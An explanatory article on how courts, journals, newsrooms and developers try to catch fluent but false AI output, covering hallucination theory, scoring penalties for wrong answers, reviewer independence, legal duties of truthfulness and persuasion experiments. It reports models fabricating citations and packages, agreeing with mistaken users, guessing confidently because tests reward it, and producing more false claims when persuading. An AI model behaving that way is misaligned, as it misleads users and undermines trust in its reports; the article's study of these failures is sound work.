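# Institutional checks on plausible but inaccurate AI output

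## Plausible text and accurate text

Institutional checks on AI output are the procedures, norms and penalties that organisations use to try to keep false but convincing machine-written text out of their work. Courts, scientific journals, newsrooms, software projects and employers have had to devise such checks since the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini came into general use. These models write equally well whether or not what they write is true, and many readers trust the result without checking it. In a survey by the British consumer group Which?, reported by TechRound, 51% of UK adults said they used AI to search the web for information. Nearly half of those users trusted the answers to a great or reasonable extent, rising to 65% among frequent users.

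### How a language model writes

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next token is. A token may be a word or a piece of one. The developer first adjusts the program on a very large body of text until its predictions match how that text continues. To write an answer, the program picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer ends.

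Developers then train models further by rewarding answers that people or automatic graders prefer, and they train newer "reasoning" models to write out a long working before the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's current flagship model, describes models learning in this way to try different strategies and recognise their mistakes. Many products also use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first fetches documents and then writes its answer from them. The extra training and the retrieval both raise the share of true sentences, but the model still writes its answer by choosing likely words, a step that doesn't check whether the resulting sentence is true.

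Fluency is therefore a poor guide to accuracy. English grammar, the tone of a medical summary and the layout of a legal citation recur throughout the training text, so a model almost always gets them right. The page number of one article, or the outcome of one minor lawsuit, may appear there once or never. When a fact is missing, the model produces something plausible by the same process, and common ways of training and scoring models reward guessing over giving no answer. Dan Klein, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of an AI company, calls the systems "plausibility engines" in Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever*.

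The cue works better with human authors, because writing smooth, detailed prose on a hard subject usually requires some study. In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, an essay in the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*, Shao (2025) argues that a fluent, confident tone encourages shallow reading because people prefer content that is easy to process. Shao concedes that the special persuasiveness of machine-made falsehoods is still speculative and needs testing.

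### Four failures

A hallucination is model output that seems plausible but is false or refers to something that does not exist. "Plausible narrative" is a broader term for any account that convinces by its fluency, coherence and detail, whether or not its claims are accurate. Such text goes wrong in at least four ways that call for different checks.

The clearest example of plausible but inaccurate text is the invented source. Researchers put 50 medical questions to five chatbots for a study in the journal *BMJ Open*. They found the citations in the answers "frequently incomplete or fabricated", according to LBC's *AI chatbots often 'hallucinate' and give inaccurate medical information*. A fabricated citation lists authors, a title and a journal in the proper form, but the article does not exist.

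A model can also cite a real source for something the source does not establish. Shao opens with a case from February 2025, when Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, cited an April Fool's article about microscopic bees powering computers as fact.

Text can mislead even when every sentence is true, if it tells a coherent story that leaves out relevant facts. Axios describes a Yale School of Medicine study in which first-year students revised their clinical notes using AI drafts. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes, but the drafts often omitted important details, including how long a symptom had lasted, and a note without that detail still reads like a complete history.

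The last failure is agreement with a mistaken user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or please its user at the expense of accuracy. Software offers a clean test of a similar failure. Programmers build on packages, ready-made components that they download by name from public registries. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) reports how 17 models answered requests that wrongly assumed a package or function existed. For npm, the main JavaScript registry, the models fabricated an answer on 94% of such prompts. The figure was 63% for PyPI, the Python registry, and 33% for Java functions. The largest models fabricated answers less often, at 87%, 50% and 15% respectively. Some of these fabrications may reflect ignorance of what the registries contain rather than deference to the user. Either way, the programmer gets code that looks like it works but is built on a false assumption.

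An invented source is the easiest of these to catch, if someone looks it up. A search takes a minute, needs no expertise and can run automatically. Close reading is no substitute for that search. In *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026), three language models judged almost 100,000 pieces of code containing deliberately generated errors. When the error was an invented package name, all three judges missed it in 83.5% of cases, compared with roughly half for other kinds of error.

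A search helps much less when a source is real but misused, because the search will find the source and falsely reassure a checker who stops there. To catch the error, the checker has to open the document, find the passage and judge whether it supports the claim. Even that can fail when an account is selective, because every sentence may be accurate. The error is an omission, and only someone with independent knowledge of the matter, such as the doctor who examined the patient, is likely to notice it. When a model agrees with a mistaken user, the person best placed to check the answer already believes the error, so nothing in the answer surprises them in a way that might prompt a second look.

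These less obvious faults are common. Journalists at 22 public service media organizations examined more than 3,000 chatbot answers about the news and found sourcing problems in 31%, factual inaccuracies in 20% and a lack of context in 14%, according to Tech Brew's *News summaries from AI chatbots have major accuracy problems* (2025).

### Families of remedy

The most familiar remedy makes the person who signs a text responsible for checking it. Organisations often turn that duty into a verification workflow, a fixed sequence of steps in which named people or tools check claims against sources before anyone uses the text. The workflow's weak point is overreliance, which means accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, also known in the literature on automated advice as automation bias. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* quotes the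 explanation in the second International AI Safety Report, of February 2026, that people overlook signs of error or believe the system's judgement is better than their own.

Adversarial review gives a separate person or model the job of finding what is wrong with a claim. One form is debate, in which two models or people argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. Adversarial review is especially attractive for checking selective accounts, because the opponent gains by bringing up whatever the account left out.

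Training for users teaches people when to doubt an answer and how to test it. Automated checks range from programs that look up every citation to proof checkers, which verify each step of a mathematical argument. A program can quickly and cheaply confirm that a source exists, but checking whether the source supports the claim is harder, for programs and people alike.

Developers and testers can also change how they score models, to penalize a wrong answer more than no answer. This encourages abstention, in which a model declines to answer or says that it does not know. It also encourages better calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. When a well-calibrated model claims 90% confidence, it is right nine times in ten.

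Finally, institutions can penalise people who pass on false output, or limit where they may use the tools. Penalties work only by prompting people to check the output. A ban prevents the tool's mistakes but also removes its benefits. Few institutions rely on one remedy. Shao separates measures that act on individuals, groups and society, and expects that no single point of intervention will be enough.

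### Kinds of evidence

There are several kinds of evidence on whether these remedies work, each with its own weakness. Theoretical arguments derive what a model or a reader will do from stated assumptions. They can explain why an error persists, but they are only as good as their assumptions and seldom yield a rate that an institution could use for planning.

In controlled experiments, researchers randomly assign people to work with or without a check, so they can attribute a difference between the groups to the check. Most of these experiments are short and artificial, and a participant who spends an hour on invented tasks, with nothing to lose from a mistake, may behave differently from a lawyer at the end of a long week.

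Technical tests put the same questions to many models and are easy to repeat, but their results depend heavily on which questions the testers chose. For example, OpenAI tests factual accuracy on conversations in which users had reported an error, and warns that error rates on these cases should be much higher than in ordinary use. Results can also depend on chance if a test asks each question only once. Researchers at Washington State University asked ChatGPT to judge more than 700 scientific claims, ten times each with identical wording. It was right about 80% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. In HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), the lead researcher says that ChatGPT called several claims true five times and false five times.

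Institutional records, such as court rulings, retraction notices and fact-checkers' published corrections, concern real work with real consequences, but they include only the errors that somebody caught. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, has published an analysis of wrong answers that chatbots gave its staff about fake images and false claims circulating online. The analysis shows that such errors occur, but it cannot show how often, because it lacks the number of correct answers. A rise in recorded errors may mean that there are more errors or that more people are looking for them.

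Case reports follow one failure closely and can show how it went undetected. Axios mentions a reporter covering AI who lost his job in 2026 after publishing quotations that a model had made up. People write up such cases because something went wrong, so a collection of them provides little evidence of how often the same habits do no harm. Surveys reach the majority of people, who have had no such failure, but they record what people say about their trust and checking, which may differ from what they do.

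### How accurate current systems are

A language model's error rate depends on which kind of error is measured, what the model is asked and whether it may look things up. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, publishes several measures because inventing a fact, misreporting a file and failing to correct a user are separate faults (CCStartup, 2026).

Models have improved quickly on questions that test factual recall. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health, business and software. Its main score runs from -100 to 100. Right answers raise the score, wrong answers lower it, and abstaining carries no penalty, so zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. In November 2025 the best model scored 4.8, and only two others scored above zero. By the autumn of 2026, a version of Google's Gemini 4 led the leaderboard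 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page with a score of 54.

The same leaderboard shows how much error remains. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest share of correct answers, 68%, and a score of 46. If the score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its definition implies, about 22% of its answers were wrong and about 10% were abstentions or partial answers. It therefore gave a wrong answer to roughly two in three of the questions it did not get right. A low rate on this measure does not prove that a model knows much. In a slightly earlier table, Artificial Analysis gave the best result, 1%, to a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B, which must have abstained or answered only partially on nearly all the questions it did not get right.

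Chatbots show a similar pattern on everyday questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in 2026, Full Fact staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions about British public life every day for ten weeks. Many answers were accurate, and none repeated the core misinformation surrounding the more sensitive topics. But the chatbots sometimes gave outdated facts as current, and several presented rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* describes some of these errors. On 15 September DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Asked how many migrants had arrived by small boat in the first half of the year, Gemini once subtracted July's arrivals from a running total that included 1 August, so its answer of 12,210 was wrong by a day's arrivals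 even though the subtraction was correct. Full Fact's chief executive, Chris Morris, thought the main problem was that the chatbots sounded equally confident whether an answer was right or out of date.

Error rates are higher on harder or more specialised questions. Major models failed to answer financial questions correctly in 57% of cases, according to research covered in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds* (Randall, 2026). In programming, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned, and the best of them did about as well as the best model of 2024. None of the five was among the strongest systems of autumn 2026, so the newest models may do better.

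Developers' own tests mostly show improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported slightly fewer factual errors for GPT-5.6 Sol than for its predecessor, and two months later the company reported substantially fewer still for GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's results are more mixed. In testing Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found "a surprising number of cases" in which the model confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones.

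Small error rates per claim also add up over a long answer. Aigazine reported that, by OpenAI's figures, 0.8% of claims from an older model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, were incorrect, but 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. A reader would have to read about 17 answers, on average, to find one with a major error, and could easily conclude from the first dozen that checking is a waste of time.

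Axios raises the worry that people may stop checking AI output if it is accurate enough often enough. That could cancel the gain from a better model. Suppose a model makes errors in 10 of every 100 reports and reviewers catch 8, so 2 get through. If a better model makes errors in only 5, but reviewers have grown used to clean reports and catch only 2, then 3 get through. Whether reviewers become that much less careful needs to be tested experimentally. Rare errors are also not the only possible reason for skipping checks, since checking can use up the hours the tool saved. A March 2026 paper that Axios cites found that service workers neglected to validate AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors, a failure of supervision that would persist at any error rate.

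## Theories of why fluent falsehoods arise and what could prevent them

A supervisor can catch a false sentence only after a model has written it. Whether developers can get models to write fewer depends on what causes them. The most detailed theory appears in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), three of whose four authors worked at OpenAI. The paper traces hallucination to the statistics of learning from text and to the way developers and testers grade models afterwards.

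"Why Language Models Hallucinate" opens with an example in which DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, was asked for the birthday of Adam Kalai, one of the paper's authors. The model was told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in the autumn.

### Errors from pretraining

Some of a model's false output repeats errors in the large body of text used for pretraining, the first stage of its training. But Kalai and colleagues show that a model would still write falsehoods if every sentence in that text were true.

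Their proof compares writing with the simpler job of sorting. Suppose a program receives a mix of statements, half of them true ones from the training source and half of them plausible false ones picked at random, and has to mark each as valid or invalid. Any language model can do this, since it gives every possible statement a probability. If there are E plausible false statements, the program marks a statement as valid when its probability is above 1/E. The model's rate of false output then obeys this inequality:

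rate of false output ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − V/E − δ

V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the share of training text above the cut-off and the share of model output above it.

The inequality holds because each kind of sorting mistake corresponds to a way the model comes to write false statements. When the program accepts a false statement, the model gives that statement a probability above 1/E, so the model will sometimes write it. When the program rejects a true statement, the model gives little probability to something that the training text contains. The missing probability goes to other statements, mostly false ones if the model is well calibrated and false statements far outnumber true ones.

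Pretraining tends to make δ small. If the model gave too much or too little probability to everything above the cut-off, rescaling those probabilities would improve its predictions, and training usually makes such simple improvements. In OpenAI's test results, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining.

Birthdays are the worst case. Each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. If the training text never mentions someone's birthday, no program can sort the right date from the wrong ones better than a coin toss, so the sorting error rate is one half. For a well-calibrated model that always names a date, the inequality gives a false output rate of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is about the same as for blind guessing.

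To estimate how many facts a model cannot learn for this reason, Kalai and colleagues use Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. The share of items that appear exactly once in the sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. An ordinary person's birthday may appear in only one obituary, whereas Einstein's appears so often that models seldom get it wrong. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The estimate is fairly tight, because a simple program that memorised every birthday it had seen and guessed the rest, abstaining as often as the training text does, would also get about 20% wrong.

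Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns, according to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a blog post announcing the paper. But a larger model still cannot work out a pet's birthday from its photograph, however many labelled photographs it has seen.

Some errors have causes other than missing facts. DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". It processes the word as a few multi-letter tokens, which makes the individual letters hard to identify. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, spells the word out before answering and gets it right. Kalai and colleagues also attribute errors to problems that no computer can solve in a reasonable time, such as breaking a secure cipher, and to questions unlike anything in the training text.

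Kalai and colleagues dispute some writers' conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They give a trivial counterexample of a program that has a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. The program never hallucinates, but it isn't designed to match the distribution of training text, which is the purpose of pretraining. To avoid errors altogether, a model has to answer "I don't know" far more often than the people who wrote its training text did, and it has to learn this in the later stages of training.

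The theory rests on a narrow idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that in the earlier framework of Kalai and Santosh Vempala, on which the 2025 paper builds, a fact is any statement that the source of documents can produce. By this definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would hallucinate whenever it wrote something absent from Wikipedia, even if it were true. The 2025 paper separates valid statements from errors and assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Real training text contains many falsehoods, so Kalai and colleagues treat their figures as minimums.

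### Grading that rewards guessing

After pretraining, developers train the model further, partly to reduce false answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists after this stage because most tests score answers as either right or wrong. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A model with no information about someone's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point if it guesses and no chance if it abstains. Abstaining is therefore never the best policy under this scoring, however unlikely a guess is to be right.

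If two models have the same knowledge, but one admits uncertainty whenever it is unsure and the other always guesses, the guesser will score higher on a right-or-wrong test. A developer who chooses between versions by score will therefore keep the guesser. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" compares this to students bluffing in written exams. Students learn outside school that bluffing can be embarrassing, whereas models are always "in 'test-taking' mode".

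The paper reports few measurements of its own. Apart from putting a handful of questions to chatbots, Kalai and colleagues reviewed the scoring of ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. The ten were drawn from two popular leaderboards, along with SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Nine of the ten gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses another language model to rate replies to real users from 1 to 10. Its instructions give 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, and 3 or 4 to a reply that does not help solve the user's problem, so "I don't know" could still score below a hallucination.

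This establishes that the incentive exists, but measuring how much hallucination it causes would take an experiment, such as training otherwise identical models under different scoring rules. Developers also choose their own training rewards and don't have to copy a leaderboard. According to *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), a change in a benchmark's scoring affects training directly only where the benchmark is also used as training material, and otherwise works through competition, by changing which models look best.

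### A penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that test instructions include a confidence threshold, t. The model should answer only if it is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

With this penalty, a model breaks even when its chance of being right equals the threshold t. If that chance is p, answering earns p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) points on average, which is positive only when p is greater than t. A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% confident would average 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points by answering, so it should abstain. At 80% confidence it would average 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so it should answer. (The paper mistakenly prints this penalty as 2, which would make guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds.) The penalty is 1 at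 a threshold of 50% and 9 at 90%. A threshold of zero gives ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Several Indian entrance exams penalise wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. One of the two things Kalai and colleagues add to this old idea is to state in the question how confident a model should be before it answers. Without a stated threshold, developers have to guess how cautious the tester wants the model to be, and a model tuned for one level of caution will score worse on a test that wants another. With one, a single model can in principle do best at every level. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration, and an auditor can test it by running the same questions at several thresholds and checking whether the share of wrong answers falls as the threshold rises.

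The other proposed addition is to put the penalties into the tests that developers already care about. Specialised tests of hallucination have existed for years, but doing well on one of them is little benefit to a developer who does badly on a dozen famous benchmarks.

OpenAI's post shows how much the scoring matters, using two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The first three rows below give the post's figures, and the other rows apply different penalties to them.

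| Per 100 questions | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong | 26 | 75 |
| Declined | 52 | 1 |
| Score with no penalty | 22 | 24 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | −4 | −51 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | −56 | −201 |

The older model, o4-mini, answers slightly more questions correctly but gives almost three times as many wrong answers, so any serious penalty for errors puts it behind the newer model. At a threshold of 75%, a program that declined every question would score zero and beat both, since even the more cautious model was right on only 46% of the questions it answered. That model might have done better if OpenAI had told it about the penalty, and the two models differ in more than their willingness to abstain, so the comparison only illustrates the argument.

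Adoption of the proposal looks patchy. A year after the proposal appeared, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* examined four benchmarks and found that none rewarded abstention. On one of them, MMLU, a widely used test with four choices per question, random guessing earns an average of 0.25 points per question and abstaining earns nothing. Some newer tests separate errors from abstentions. SimpleQA counts unattempted questions separately, and the AA-Omniscience index subtracts wrong answers from right ones, which is equivalent to a confidence threshold of 50%. A stricter threshold would change the index's results considerably. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, for example, Claude Fable 5.1 would fall from 46 to about 2.

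The rule also has limits that Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. It treats all errors alike, so a date that is wrong by one day is penalized as heavily as an invented court case. Ideally the penalty would reflect the harm an error does, but harm varies with the user and the purpose, and they think measuring it is impractical for a general test. The rule also works best for short answers. Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 claims and is 98% sure of each. If the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is correct is only about 67%, so at a threshold of 75% the model should refuse to write it, which few users would want. It would be more useful to leave out the least certain claims or mark them as uncertain, but a three-way score cannot easily reward that.

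Fetching documents before answering does not remove the problem. Under right-or-wrong grading, a model whose search finds nothing still does better by guessing.

### Can models follow the rule?

A threshold only helps if the model can estimate how likely it is to be right. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), a reply to OpenAI, argues that it can't, because a language model represents which words go together and has no connection to the things they refer to. It therefore cannot detect when it lacks grounds for an answer. On this view, if developers reward "I don't know", the model will learn which kinds of question usually call for that phrase and reproduce it as it does any other pattern. Better tests might then reduce hallucination somewhat but could not eliminate it.

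Experiments with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, count against the strong form of this claim. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) measured the model's confidence by taking the probabilities it gave to its possible answers and adjusting them to match its actual accuracy. The model made more errors when its confidence was low. When it could abstain, confidence was the best predictor of whether it did, among the factors the researchers compared. It became more likely to answer than to abstain at a confidence of about 77%, although nobody had given it a threshold. The signal might still be a learned pattern, as *Incentives or Ontology?* would suggest, but it tracks the chance of error, which is what the scoring rule needs.

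The harder problem is getting models to adjust their caution to the stakes. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models the penalty for a wrong answer and let them abstain. They mostly kept answering. As the penalty rose, average scores fell well below zero, especially on difficult question sets such as Humanity's Last Exam, even though the models could have scored zero by always abstaining. Adding an instruction to use their confidence to decide whether to answer made almost no difference to their confidence or choices.

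The two results are compatible. A model can have a built-in level of caution that depends on its confidence and still fail to raise that level when a user says that mistakes would be serious. An instruction such as "answer only if you are 95% sure" may therefore have little effect, and an institution should test it before relying on it.

Training seems to work better than instructions. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) gave models a partial reward for saying "I don't know" during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards good answers. A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Because the reward was fixed, each model learned only one level of caution. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) says that earlier attempts to train a single model to adjust to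 different stated confidence targets had failed, and claims the first success. The claim dates from October 2026 and needs independent replication.

Caution can also make a model less useful. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), instructions to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o and its smaller version from hallucinating on a 50-question test, but also made both models decline 10% of the questions they could have answered. Although that is only a few questions on such a small test, a doctor or lawyer who repeatedly gets no answer to a reasonable question may switch to a less cautious product.

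OpenAI also says in its post that a model does not have to be large to recognize its limits. A small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, while a model with some knowledge of it has to estimate whether that knowledge is enough to answer. This may be why a very small model had the lowest rate of wrong answers in the AA-Omniscience table.

### Indifference to truth

Philosophers have described the same behaviour in different terms. Harry Frankfurt's *On Bullshit* distinguishes the liar, who tries to lead the listener away from what the liar believes is true, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether a statement is true so long as it has the desired effect. Much of what a bullshitter says may happen to be true.

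*Beyond Accuracy* (Li, Yi and Chen, 2025) notes that Hicks and colleagues applied this idea to language models in 2024. On this view, the word "hallucination" is misleading because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it, whereas a language model writes true and false sentences by the same process. It is neither lying when it invents a citation nor telling the truth, in the ordinary sense, when it gives a real one.

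The usual reply is that models do represent some facts, including facts about their own reliability. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier research which found that a model's internal activity carries information about whether its statements are accurate. Such information can also affect what a model does, since GPT-4o abstains more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong, which a program wholly indifferent to truth would not do.

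Defenders of the bullshit account can answer that a speaker can have information about the truth without being governed by it. Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the facts. The models that kept guessing as the penalties rose fit this description better than GPT-4o does. Frankfurt was also describing a speaker's attitude, and whether a language model has attitudes is a separate dispute. An institution does not need to settle that dispute to check a model's output. It matters more how strongly a claim's truth affects the chance that the model will write it, and this effect is strong for well-known facts and weak for obscure ones.

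### Why checks need to be independent

If no single source of text is reliable, having several reviewers check the text can help, but how much depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose three reviewers each miss 40% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 6.4%, of errors get past all three. That share rises to 40% if they all miss the same errors, which is no better than using one reviewer.

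Real reviewers fall somewhere in between, and a few shared blind spots are enough to undo most of the benefit. Suppose a quarter of all errors are invisible to all three reviewers, and each reviewer independently catches 80% of the rest. Each still catches 60% of errors overall, as before, but all three now miss 25.6% of errors instead of 6.4%. A fourth reviewer with the same blind spot would lower that figure only to about 25.1%, whereas a fourth fully independent reviewer would have reduced the original 6.4% to under 2.6%.

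Pretraining theory gives a reason to expect language models to share blind spots. Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so a fact that appears only once on the web is likely to be hard for all of them. In the code-review test, 83.5% of invented package names were missed by all three models. If the models had erred independently and at the same rate, each would have had to miss about 94% of the names to produce that result. They may each have missed that many, or they may have missed fewer but tended to miss the same ones. An institution could distinguish these cases by recording which items each reviewer misses, as well as its average success rate.

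People can share blind spots too. Three editors who read the same smooth paragraph can all be misled by its style. If the second editor knows that the first has approved it, their judgements are no longer independent. Checking a chatbot's claim by asking another chatbot may not help, because both may rely on the same incomplete public record.

Checks are more independent when they use different evidence. A librarian who looks up a citation in a catalogue is as likely to catch an error in a convincing paragraph as in an unconvincing one. Checks are also more independent when reviewers cannot see one another's verdicts. Adversarial review, including debate, gives participants different incentives.

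More checks also mean more false alarms. If three independent reviewers each wrongly question 5% of correct claims, an institution that investigates every questioned claim will investigate about 14% of the correct ones. It then has to pay for that work or start ignoring warnings. This is a reason to prefer checks that rarely raise false alarms, such as looking up a citation in a complete catalogue, to another reviewer's general opinion.

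### Standards and legal duties

Independent checks place the work on the people who use the models, and several authors would put more of it on the companies that make them. One reason is that caution can put a developer at a disadvantage. A company whose model declines half the questions in a test will fall behind on accuracy leaderboards unless its competitors do the same or the leaderboards change. In a 2024 University of Oxford press release, the legal scholar Sandra Wachter says that current incentives favour limiting developers' liability and maximising profit over "making the technology more truthful".

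*Truthful AI* (2021), by Owain Evans and colleagues, proposed standards of truthfulness for AI systems and institutions to judge whether systems met them. Because asking whether a model lied raises the question of whether it has intentions, the paper concentrates on "negligent falsehoods", which are, roughly, false statements that a system could reasonably have been expected to avoid. By this standard, an invented citation that a catalogue search would have exposed would be much harder to excuse than a wrong answer about an unrecorded event.

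The standard resembles negligence in law, and it is hard to apply for the same reason: someone must decide how much care is reasonable. The errors a system can be expected to avoid also change as the technology improves. In 2021 few chatbots could look up a source before answering, and now many can, so an error that was once excusable may no longer be.

In *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024) ask whether European law already imposes such a duty. They are concerned with "careless speech", their term for confident output containing subtle falsehoods, oversimplifications or bias. In a seminar summary published by the University of Toronto, Wachter argues that these small untruths can degrade and homogenise knowledge as they accumulate. A single one may not harm anyone enough for them to sue.

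Wachter and two colleagues examined European human rights law, the AI Act, the Digital Services Act, the Product Liability Directive and the then-proposed AI liability directive. They found only limited, sector-specific duties to tell the truth, and they propose a wider duty for providers of both general and single-purpose language models. Their precedents include the duties of scientists, teachers, archivists and librarians, and a German case in which Google was held liable for defamatory autocomplete suggestions. The case supports their argument because autocomplete, like a chatbot, assembles text from statistical patterns.

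The theory of scoring suggests that a strict version of the duty might lead companies to withhold useful answers, because a fine for false answers works like a penalty for wrong answers on a test. If a false answer costs a company 99 times what a right answer earns it, the company should let its model answer only when the model estimates a more than 99% chance of being right. Users would then lose all the answers with an estimated 95% chance of being right, including many they could easily have checked. A duty to take reasonable precautions would distort the product less than a duty to be right every time, but it would be harder to enforce, because a regulator would have to examine how the company works as well as what its model writes.

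### The accuracy paradox

Li and colleagues object to making accuracy the main aim. They show that regulators have widely adopted it. The British data protection authority has applied the legal principle of accuracy to generative AI output, and its Swedish counterpart recommends retrieval, confidence thresholds and human review to satisfy it. Developers also advertise accuracy when they release new models.

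Li and colleagues describe an "accuracy paradox" in which efforts to reduce hallucination by raising accuracy can create new harms or worsen old ones. As a system becomes more accurate, it gains authority, and its users examine its output less. Li and colleagues accept that improving accuracy reduces some hallucinations, but they object to regulators who treat it as a sufficient measure of safety.

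One of their arguments is that a selective account can persuade without containing a false statement. For example, a chatbot asked to compare two pension plans might describe the advantages of one in detail and those of the other in a sentence. Threshold scoring would not catch this, since a model loses no points for what it leaves out. Li and colleagues add that training on human ratings rewards answers that please. There is also experimental evidence that training on human approval makes models more convincing.

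A wider concern is that when millions of people consult a few similar systems, even accurate answers may lead them towards the same sources and the same way of framing a question, and they may lose practice at working things out for themselves. Accuracy scores rate one answer at a time, so they cannot detect this kind of change across a population.

The paradox is a conceptual argument, and its weakest point is that it depends on how much less careful users become as systems improve, which Li and colleagues do not measure. The worry Axios raised about people who stop checking depends on the same trend. Li and colleagues' point about selective accounts is stronger because it does not depend on users becoming less careful.

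Several of the harms listed are also failures of accuracy. ChatGPT falsely told a Norwegian man that he had murdered his children, and an Air Canada chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after his flight. Better accuracy would have prevented both, so it is still a necessary goal, though an incomplete one.

### Who would decide what is true

Every proposal to reward or require truth needs somebody to decide what is true. Public records usually settle when someone was born or whether a court case exists. It is much harder to judge whether a summary of a war or an economic policy is fair. A regulator with power over such summaries could favour the government that appoints it, and companies might avoid penalties by having their models repeat the official view or refuse to discuss the subject.

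*Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?* calls for providers to align their models with truth through "open, democratic processes". Because a vote cannot settle a question of fact, public participation makes more sense for choosing procedures, such as which kinds of source count as evidence, how to present expert disagreement and how to appeal against a ruling. Li and colleagues prefer oversight by several bodies, along with tests that allow for more than one reasonable view. This makes it harder for any one authority to impose its opinion, though a company can also more easily find a body that approves of its product.

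The problem remains if nothing changes, because developers already choose the training text, write the answer keys and instruct the people who rate answers. Outsiders have few ways to challenge these choices.

A regulator could avoid most of the controversy by ruling only on claims that a public record can settle, such as whether a source exists and whether a quotation appears in it. This would cover invented citations and many other hallucinations, but not selective and slanted accounts, where Li and colleagues think accuracy rules are weakest. People are also most likely to disagree about who should judge those accounts.

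## Experiments on persuasion and on whether readers check

Regulators would have less need to decide what is true if readers could tell accurate from inaccurate text themselves. Researchers have tested that ability by having models argue with thousands of people and checking the arguments. They have also planted wrong answers in a task and recorded how many people acted on them. Readers missed many errors, though how many depended on how much they already knew and how easily they could check an answer.

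### Persuasion and accuracy

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

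For each conversation, the researchers randomly assigned the model one of eight strategies. An instruction to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the plain instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many commentators had feared, added less than half a point on average.

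The strategy that persuaded best also produced more false claims. Hackenburg and colleagues used a model with web search to rate 466,769 claims, after confirming on a sample that its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They found that 81% of the claims were accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. It also made more checkable claims per conversation, over 25 compared with fewer than 10. They estimate that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move opinion by 15.9 points, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

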